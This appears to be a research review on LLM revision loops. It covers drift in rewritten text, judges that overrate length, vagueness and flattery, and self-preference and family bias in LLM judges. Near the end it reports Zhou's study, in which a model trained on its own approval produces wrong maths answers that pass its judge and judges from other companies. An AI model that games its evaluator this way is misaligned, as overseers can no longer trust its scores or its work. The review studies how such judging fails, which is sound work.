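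Some of the changes affect how a story is told. The rewrites had more abstract nouns and more hindsight, with phrases such as "looking back", but fewer explanations using words like "because". GPT-3.5 had made a similar change to the choral speaking essay when the judge asked for deeper reflection, replacing a joke with general sentences about leadership. Nobody asked for deeper reflection in these rewrites, so models may make this kind of change without a judge's request.

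The experiment had no human readers. Van Nuenen acknowledges that people may not notice some of the changes, and an editor might have made many of them too.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compare revisions by language models with revisions by people. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and measured changes in meaning with a program that places texts with similar meanings close together.

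The students made small changes in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and their essays ended up in a region that contained no human-written essay. This happened even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. The students had received the same comments as the models, so the comments alone cannot explain the shared direction. No language-model judge was involved.

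Claude Haiku reversed part of one student's argument when asked only to correct grammar. The student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their "perks" did not outweigh their "persistent cons". Claude's version gave the opposite reason, that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready.

Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting mostly preserved meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changed meaning substantially. Both used the same kind of similarity measure but had different baselines. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues used human revisions as the baseline. A rewrite can be much closer to its original than a random text is and still change more than a human revision would.

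### Rewriting the same text many times

Both experiments stopped after one rewrite, so they cannot show whether drift continues over many rounds. Research on repeated paraphrasing suggests that a text often changes quickly at first and then alternates between similar versions.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds, each time rewording their previous output. The paraphrases typically settled into a two-step cycle. For example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

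To measure this, the researchers calculated the edit distance between each version and the one from two rounds earlier, scaled so that identical texts have a distance of 0. With $\bar{d}$ as the average of these distances over a run, their measure is

$$\tau = 1 - \bar{d}$$

$\tau$ was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across the models. In a test on whole paragraphs, it was 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.86 for polishing, the task closer to a revision loop. A text that has stopped changing would also score 1, so a high value does not prove a cycle, but the researchers' round-by-round comparisons do show the alternation.

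The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four models or four prompts. The other models' paraphrases also became increasingly predictable to Llama3-8B over successive rounds. The models therefore seem to share some of the tendencies that produce these cycles, so using a different model in each round may not prevent drift.

However, the design probably strengthened the cycles. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. This selection favours predictable text, even without a judge. Choosing among the ten at random weakened the cycles.

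Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on randomness over 50 rounds of rephrasing. When models always chose the most probable next word, they soon repeated themselves. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With some randomness, the models produced many more new sentences and rarely repeated whole paragraphs exactly. This result is compatible with the earlier one because Geng and colleagues counted exact repeats, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity. Most revision loops include some randomness, so near repeats are more likely than perfect cycles.

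A cycle also doesn't show that different texts move toward one style, since each text could settle into its own cycle. Testing this requires widely varied starting texts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes an experiment that uses them, with each model in a chain rewriting the previous model's text. In its summary of telephone-game experiments, *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that toxicity, positivity and difficulty all moved toward equilibrium values. These are broad properties, and evidence that the use of contractions, commas or first-person pronouns keeps converging over many rounds is still lacking.

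### What readers think of accumulating edits

The models' habit of adding material has a clearer downside. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised documents in ten steps, suggesting changes at each step and carrying out five of them. Human raters compared the result with the original on a five-point scale and checked whether the model had made each change as intended. The table gives the estimated differences from Claude.

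| Model | Correctness of edits | Readers' rating | Text inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.48 | +0.21 | −9,561 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.51 | +0.58 | −8,034 |

(The unit of inserted text is apparently characters.)

Claude carried out its edits most accurately and inserted far more text than the other two, but it received the lowest ratings. A model can follow each suggestion correctly and still make the document worse, because the suggestion may be bad or the document may not need more material. A judge that checks only whether the generator followed its advice would miss this.

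However, the amount of inserted text cannot explain the whole ranking, because Gemini inserted about 1,500 more characters than GPT-4o but scored almost 0.4 points higher. The researchers also did not randomly assign documents to long or short insertions, so something else about the heavily expanded documents may have lowered their ratings. GPT-4o, which inserted the least, produced a steady rise in perceived quality over the ten steps, so long sequences of revisions can help.

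The suggestions already showed the preference for adding. All three models often used verbs such as "add" and "include", while professional editors working on some of the same documents more often wrote "remove", "rewrite" or "replace". The researchers had chosen varied suggestions because the models otherwise tended to offer similar and superficial ones. This choice may have led to some unnecessary additions.

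This loop had no scores, so the models cannot have made the additions to raise one. But each model generated its own advice, which could already have been shaped by the preferences it applies as a critic. The researchers also asked each model which of its suggestions were good enough to accept. None of the models matched the human ratings reliably, whether or not the prompt included examples or the document itself. A judge running on the same model would therefore probably accept many additions that readers dislike.

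### Features that judges overrate

Drift toward one style inflates scores only if the judge overrates that style. Xu and colleagues tested this with 100 Yoruba sentences that another system, Madlad400-10b, had translated into English. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored these translations, paraphrased them in their own styles and scored the paraphrases. The prompt did not ask them to improve the translations.

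Before the paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini gave the translations lower scores than the converted BLEURT scores. Afterwards, bias rose for all three models. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a fall in quality that the models scored as an improvement. They published the results as a chart, without exact figures.

The models were not told to correct errors, so there was little reason to expect their paraphrases to be more accurate translations. The result is therefore better evidence of a preference for style than the ten-round loop, where the models were also trying to fix mistakes. Some of the increase in bias may still come from BLEURT, which could penalise unusual but correct wording. Because GPT-4 and Gemini did not score each other's paraphrases, the experiment cannot separate a model's preference for its own style, perhaps because the wording is familiar, from a preference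 for a style that many models share.

In the ten-round loop, Xu and colleagues also measured fluency and understandability with UniEval, a trained metric that estimates several qualities of a text. Both rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, although the translations did not improve according to BLEURT or the human annotator. Readers may well have found the later versions smoother, as professional translators did with newer models' output. But nobody rated the fluency of the Yoruba translations by hand, and UniEval may overrate polished text. The loop also kept only versions the model scored higher, so the rise in fluency could come from drift, the judge's comments or selection.

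Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Because both answers in the final pair were model rewrites, any general effect of rewriting should be about the same for both.

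For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The LLM judges preferred the more flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness, favouring vague answers more than people did.

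A preference for vagueness would help explain the higher depth scores that came with general sentences about trust and inspiration in the choral speaking essay. But the answers in this experiment were mostly short replies to questions, and the vagueness pairs were about scientific topics. Readers may accept general reflections more readily in a personal essay than in an answer about language research.

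The reward models strongly preferred lists, but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. If readers like a list as much as the judge does, adding one can raise the score without inflating it. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chat models, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. A revision loop could then raise both the judge's and the human scores without making the text more useful.

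Judges do not always reward length. In Li and colleagues' experiment on research papers, the reviewers favoured AI-written papers, which were shorter than the human-written ones and had shorter sentences and paragraphs. The AI-written papers also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, both of which also increased when personal stories were rewritten. But the AI-written and human-written papers differed in content too, so this does not show that vocabulary raised the scores. The reviewer's scores also rose when human-written papers were rephrased, which is better evidence that wording affects scores because the rephrasing was meant to keep the content the same.

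In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated the fluency of human-written and AI-written stories without knowing who had written them. The people gave the human stories an average of 3.44 and the AI stories 3.63, a difference that could be chance. The model gave them 4.43 and 5.00. Every AI story got a perfect score from the model, so its ratings could not show which of those stories were more fluent. In a revision loop, scores would soon reach the ceiling and stay there, however the writing changed.

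The rubric, as well as the judge's taste, may contribute to such differences. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) attributes the higher totals of AI essays on a Korean school rubric to a narrower set of formal criteria, not to better writing in every respect. A rubric that gives many points for organisation and correct language will favour polished text even if the judge applies it perfectly. Human and LLM scores can also agree poorly on less formal qualities. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between them for creativity.

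These comparisons mostly use ordinary raters and finished answers. Researchers could directly measure how much a judge overrates length and polish by having expert readers score several versions of the same text, each longer or more polished than the last.

### Running the same loop with and without a judge

The evidence for drift comes mainly from rewriting without a judge, while the evidence for judges' preferences comes mainly from texts that nobody revised in response to those judges. To measure how much each contributes in a revision loop, researchers would need to vary only the judging and keep the starting drafts and generator the same.

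Let $s_0$ be some measure of style in the original drafts, such as their average length. Let $s_N$ be its value after several rounds without a judge, and $s_A$ its value after the same number of rounds with judge A. Then

$$s_A - s_0 = (s_N - s_0) + (s_A - s_N)$$

The first bracket measures drift and the second measures the pull of judge A. In an invented example, letters about the broken boiler start at an average of 200 words.

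| Loop (all numbers invented) | Final length | Drift | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 230 | +30 | 0 |
| Judge A, ordinary rubric | 290 | +30 | +60 |
| Judge B, rubric rewarding brevity | 190 | +30 | −40 |

Drift would be the better explanation if the final texts were about the same length in all three loops. Here length changes with the judge, so the judge is responsible for part of the change. The judges should differ in model as well as rubric, since two judges running on the same model may favor the same kind of writing.

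Researchers should divide the judged loops into three groups. The first should receive only comments, the second should receive comments and scores, and the third should receive both and keep only the highest-scoring version. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of selection for the effect of advice. They should also run each loop several times to average out chance differences.

Besides comparing style, the test should have human readers and fresh copies of both judges score the originals and the final texts from every loop. Suppose judge A gives scores two points higher to the 230-word letters revised without a judge than to the originals, but readers see no improvement. Drift alone would then be enough to inflate the score, and hiding the judge's comments from the generator would not solve the problem. If inflation appeared only in letters revised for judge A, changing the judge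 or its rubric would be a more promising remedy.

The experiments on patent drafts and transcribed tables each included a revision loop without a judge's comments, and rewriting alone accounted for much of the change in score or accuracy. Neither comparison measured changes in style.

Even the proposed test would not show where a model's default style came from. Developers often train chat models with reward models, which can exaggerate human preferences. In one set of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Yet the models in their experiments preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs. If training on such rewards helped form the default style, some of what the test counts as drift came from an earlier judge, the reward model.

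## Judging one's own model's work and another's

In most of the revision loops described so far, one model both wrote the text and judged it. If that model overrates its own work, a different judge should reduce the inflation. How much a different judge helps depends on why models prefer their own work. Researchers have proposed that the preferred work may really be better, that a judge may recognise its own writing, and that a judge may favour text it finds predictable or text from a related model.

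Like self-attribution bias, self-preference causes inflation only if it grows as the text changes, or begins when the model rewrites somebody else's draft.

### When the preferred answer really is better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models are right to prefer their own answers. It used mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers a program can check. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing which model wrote each answer.

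Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the other answer was seldom the correct one. In an invented example, suppose the model's own answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons and the other answer is right in the remaining 4. The model chooses its own answer in 95 of the 96 and in 3 of the 4. It is then right in 95 of the 98 cases where it chooses its own answer, but wrong in 3 of the 4 cases where the other answer is right. Those few cases matter most in a revision loop, because a correct answer needs no revision.

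The 86% may reflect misunderstanding rather than favouritism, however. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably find its own wrong answer convincing, and might accept the same answer from anyone else. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, which suggests that poor checking is part of the problem.

For writing that has no answer key, such as most essays and letters, researchers have often measured self-preference by how often a judge prefers its own work. This measure mixes quality with bias, because the best writer in a group should win most comparisons even when the judge is perfectly fair. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same point about a model that beats a much weaker one every time.

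A better method is to keep one answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models and 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, which were unnamed and in random order. Let $r_k$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives an answer written by model $j$, with 1 the best. The bias of judge $j$ on that answer is

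$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

The bias measure is the average rank an answer gets from the seven outside judges minus the rank it gets from its own model. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing well does not by itself make a model look biased. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than outside judges did. The table shows four of the eight models, and its two middle columns are calculated from the published win rates and average ranks.

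| Judge | Win rate for its own answers | Its average rank for them | Outside judges' average rank | Published bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol won less often but had three times as much bias.

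The comparison controls for the quality of the answer but not for the skill of the judge. An unskilled judge that ranks partly at random will place its own weak answers closer to the middle than skilled outsiders do. A very skilled judge may put its own strong answers first more reliably than other judges do. Both effects would look like mild self-preference and could explain some of the bias of Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Opus 5. They do not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias well, because Sol ranked its own answers near the top and the outsiders ranked them near the middle. Sol's rankings may still reflect merits that the outsiders' rankings do not. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures disagreement between models, not error.

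### Longer conversations and stricter scores

Ansari and colleagues also had each of the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. The same models judged the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns, which gave 1,600 judgments at each length. As a panel, they ranked their own conversations 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 positions higher than outside judges did. The differences between lengths could easily be due to chance.

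The results for Qwen 3.5 122B show why the win rate is misleading. Its conversations ranked first overall at two turns and last at eight, and its win rate for its own work fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its bias changed much less, from 0.62 to 0.41 positions, so it still favoured its own conversations when they ranked last.

Claude Opus 5 scored its own conversations lower than outside judges did at every length, by 0.53 points out of 5 at two turns and 0.14 at eight. But it ranked them higher than the outside judges did, although the difference at two turns was too small to be clear. A strict judge can give all work low scores and still rank its own first. The same may be true of the three models in Alexander's experiment that graded their own data science projects more harshly than other graders did.

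Ansari and colleagues made the shorter conversations by cutting the longer ones, and no model rewrote anything, so the extra turns were not extra rounds of revision. The experiment is evidence that a judge's bias does not steadily grow as it reads more of its own model's work, but rewriting could still change the work in ways that the judge increasingly overrates.

### Recognising one's own writing

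*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The researchers showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries, one of which the model had written. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

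To test whether recognition affects preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. Trained models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The models did not generally prefer summaries written after training to those written before it, so the training had not simply made their writing better.

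The models may also have carried over a habit from training. They had learned to pick their own summary from a pair, and may have done the same when asked which of two summaries was better, without using authorship to judge quality. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and found that these models followed the same trend. But a model that tends to answer the questions about authorship and quality in the same way would also follow it.

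Before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with its confidence that the summary was better. The researchers acknowledge that correlation does not prove causation, and they had no human ratings of these summaries to show which preferences were mistaken.

### Favouring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler mechanism. A model's own text is easy for it to predict, so a judge that favours predictable text will favour its own work even without recognising it as its own. They tested eight judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had already chosen between two models' answers.

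GPT-4 had the largest measured bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues define bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

Even this measure can show bias when a judge is only recognising quality, because people sometimes choose the worse answer. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95 of 100 pairs and that people choose wrongly 10% of the time (both invented figures). They will prefer the other answer in about 14 pairs, but it will be better in only 4 or 5 of those. A perfect judge would agree with people about 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4's answer and 32% when they chose the other, and the difference would appear as a bias of 0.67. GPT-4's 0.52 therefore does not establish favouritism.

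The researchers' test of predictability is more informative. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often models and people preferred the first answer. Four of the six open models in the main test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most models, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference. Newer Llama models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, their most biased judge, so they could not test whether predictability explains its bias.

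Experiments by van Nuenen and by Wang and colleagues showed that rewriting tends to make text more predictable. In a revision loop, a judge that favours predictable text could therefore score each revision higher than the last, even if readers saw no improvement.

Replacing the judge might not prevent score inflation. In both experiments, the rewrites became more predictable even to a model that had not written them. If a rewrite becomes easier for many models to predict, a judge from another company may also overrate it.

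### Kinship between models

A judge may also favour work by related models. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they could also share a writing style and standards for judging answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks by addressing response style and post-training data.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers. Three trained people scored each answer too. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, their model of judge $j$'s score is

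$$\text{score} = a_j + b_j H + \gamma_j\,\text{own} + \lambda\,\text{family}$$

$H$ is the average human score. The terms $a_j$ and $b_j$ allow for a judge that is generally lenient or uses a wider scale. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 for answers by related models. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ is the extra score that a judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.

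This corrects a weakness in the definition of self-bias used for the Yoruba translations, which also counts a judge's generosity to everyone.

GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but about as large as the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

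Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from all four of the open model families they tested, including Llama, favored answers from related models. No judge assessed its own answers. Their results also show that the usual comparison can be badly wrong.

| Family | Judge's support for its own family minus its support for others | Own judge's support for the family minus other judges' support |
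|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Yi | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The first measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Across the four families, it correlated at 0.95 with answer quality. The second measure compares different judges on the same family's answers, and by that measure Qwen and Yi are equally biased. Gemma's bias by the second measure was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4.

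Awuni and colleagues then measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in its own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Predictability therefore seems to overlap heavily with family membership, though this does not prove that it causes the preference. Some of the effect remained, perhaps because models in the same family share standards as well as phrasing, or because the researchers measured probability only over the first 400 characters of each answer.

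### What happens when the writing style is removed

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having models select sentences instead of writing stories. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, then all ten rated the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

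In the raw scores, seven of the ten judges rated their own sets above the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best. After accounting for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, judges favored their own sets by an average of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 points when the researchers removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same scores.

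A judge that gives all work the same rating can appear to favour its own. Suppose the other judges rate Llama's sets a point below average, while Llama rates every set the same. Once the calculation allows for the low quality of Llama's sets, Llama appears to give them an extra point. But it would overrate equally weak sets from any other model by the same amount.

Individual judges may also be biased even when the average is close to zero, because some may favour their own choices while others are too hard on theirs. Chae and colleagues found large differences between judges, and two judges rated their own sets significantly below the others in the raw scores.

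Chae and colleagues report that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers. This fits the effect of the two undiscriminating judges. Chae and colleagues also argue that their result counts against familiarity as a cause, because each model made characteristic choices and should have found its own sets familiar. But a familiar choice of ingredients is different from predictable wording, so their experiment does not rule out that wording drives self-preference in essays and medical answers.

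### Why labels mattered in one experiment and not in others

In a second test, Chae and colleagues chose pairs of sets that the judge had rated about equally without labels. They then presented every set under both of two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", regardless of which was true. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and all ten judges rated sets labelled as their own above those labelled as another's. The true author made no significant difference to the scores.

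Six judges produced this gap by both raising their scores for the "own" label and lowering them for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 significantly raised its scores for the "own" label without lowering them for the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "other" label.

In the medical study, by contrast, bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on 200 questions, when the judges could see which model had written each answer. Khullar and colleagues also found that naming a code patch's author changed ratings little when the patch was in a user turn.

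Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that it was the author, while the medical prompts named the models. A model may not know its own exact name, especially if its training data predates its release. The medical judges also ranked eight competing answers together, whereas Chae's judges scored each set on its own for subjective qualities.

The effects are also closer in size than they sound. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. The code ratings typically varied by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, or at most about 6% of the range. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility, so labels did not simply make the judges more lenient.

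In a revision loop, a label would inflate scores mainly if it changed between drafts, for instance if the prompt called the first draft a student's and all later drafts "your own". A neutral label would avoid this but would not remove self-attribution bias, which depends on where the work appears in the conversation.

### What changing the judge can remove

Let model A write and judge the drafts, while model B scores them without influencing the loop. The gap between judge A and human readers can then be split as

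$$J_A - H = (J_A - J_B) + (J_B - H)$$

In an invented example, A's score rises by 2.0 points during the loop, B's by 0.8 and the readers' by 0.3. A's score is therefore inflated by 1.7 points. Of this, 1.2 points come from changes that raise A's score more than B's, and the other 0.5 is also present in B's score. Reporting B's score instead of A's would remove only the 1.2 points. B can have its own biases, so the average of several outside judges would give a better estimate.

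If B guided the revisions instead of A, the generator would follow B's comments, and the draft could move towards whatever B overrates. This may replace A's private bias with B's. A third judge or a group of human readers would have to score the result to show whether it had improved.

The research paper experiments offer some evidence of private bias. DeepSeek's scores rose more than those of outside models, and GPT reviewers responded most to GPT rewrites, though both results have other possible explanations. But in Kim's table experiment, judges from other companies also failed to identify the better transcriptions, which suggests a shared weakness.

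Hiring provides a clearer example of a preference that several models may share. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people and had models write a new summary for each one from the rest of the résumé. A model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only the two summaries. After controlling for writing quality, the researchers found that bias towards the model's own summary ranged from 67% to 82% across major models.

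In their regression, bias is the probability of choosing the model's own summary minus the probability of choosing the other, so a bias of 82% means the model chose its own about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries.

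Much of this apparent self-preference may be a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o's bias against human summaries exceeded 80%, but it showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own, with a bias of 69% against Llama 3.3-70B and 28% against GPT-4o. Using a different judge might therefore remove some of DeepSeek's advantage but leave much of GPT-4o's. Every pair in the experiment included the judge's own summary, so testing for a general preference would require judges to compare human summaries with those written by another model.

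The best evidence for using an unrelated judge comes from questions with exact answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models solve problems and other models decide whether each solution was correct. They define the gain from checking as

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

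If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Stronger models more often accepted wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but were slightly better at rejecting wrong answers from other families.

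Even without favouritism, a model's check of its own work may also add little because the model has already caught the errors it can find. Newer reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, against 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A checker with different weaknesses can find more of the remaining errors.

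These experiments use repeated sampling, in which a model tries again until the checker accepts an answer. The checker gives no comments to guide a revision, so it cannot steer the writing towards its own preferences. *RealCritic* (2025) comes closer to a revision loop by repeating self-critique and cross-critique over several rounds. Three of its six models became steadily less effective, while o1-mini kept a strong improvement over the original solutions. Because results differed between models, it is hard to attribute a gain or loss to the judge's identity alone.

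Nobody appears to have run the same revision loop with the generator, a related model and an unrelated model as judges, and then had people rate the results. Pan and colleagues had human ratings for the essays but always used the generator as the judge. Alexander used different models as judges but had no human ratings, and instead checked whether the projects ran. The Anthropic engineer's account of revising web pages with a separate judge does not compare judges from different model families.

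## Wrong answers that the judge finds convincing

A judge from an unrelated model can still approve a wrong answer, because the answer may look right to anyone who has not solved the problem. In many revision loops, the judge gets only the task and the proposed answer, with no reference answer. If it rates how plausible the answer looks, revision can raise the score by making mistakes harder to notice, even if the judge does not favor its own model's work.

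In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotators generally agreed with the changes.

The problem is worst on questions the judge cannot answer itself. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), analysts marked 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. The table shows how well three judges agreed with the analysts (higher is better).

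| Judge | Questions it can answer, no reference | Questions it cannot answer, no reference | Cannot answer, its own answer as reference | Cannot answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

A correct reference helped the judge far more than its own wrong answer did. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. But many tasks, such as writing summaries, essays and letters, have no single correct answer. For summaries, a reference seemed to make the judge report errors in correct sentences, although that effect was close to the noise.

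### Training a model on its own approval

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou tested what happens when a model optimises its answers against a judge that has no reference answers. The main experiment changes the model's weights, which a revision loop does not do, so it is evidence of the judge's weakness but not of how fast revision exploits it.

Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. For a hidden, exact check, a program compared the model's answers on 1,319 other questions with the answer key. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode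 and asking only for a final answer and a trace of the working.

| Qwen3-4B on the test questions | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

(The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last row comes from one of them.)

The final gap between approval and accuracy is about 74 percentage points, but 51 of those points were there at the start. Score inflation, as this report defines it, is the increase of about 23 points. In longer runs of five iterations, the judge's pass rate rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy remained flat.

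When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved, the judge's pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method. The wrong answers that the judge approved after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors.

The wrong answers also convinced judges from other companies. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them at the start and 57% at the end, while Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. A panel that required approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training a model to satisfy the whole panel raised the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. These results are a stronger reason not to rely on changing the judge than the evidence on self-preference, because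 the judges from other companies were not in the generator's model family.

How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the generator is wrong. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $r$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - ar$$

The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. When the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step and got 84% of a related set of problems right, the gap was only about 9 points. The risk of a large gap is greatest on tasks that are hard for the generator.

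Zhou also ran a version without training, which is closer to a revision loop that keeps the best-scored draft. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Choosing the programs it rated highest raised the pass rate by its own judgment from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Making the judge answer first

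Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a subset of 128 questions when told to work out the problem before giving a verdict. The rate dropped to 1.2% when the judge had to write its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, even though the proposed answer was already in its prompt. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well on the full test set, where the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers.

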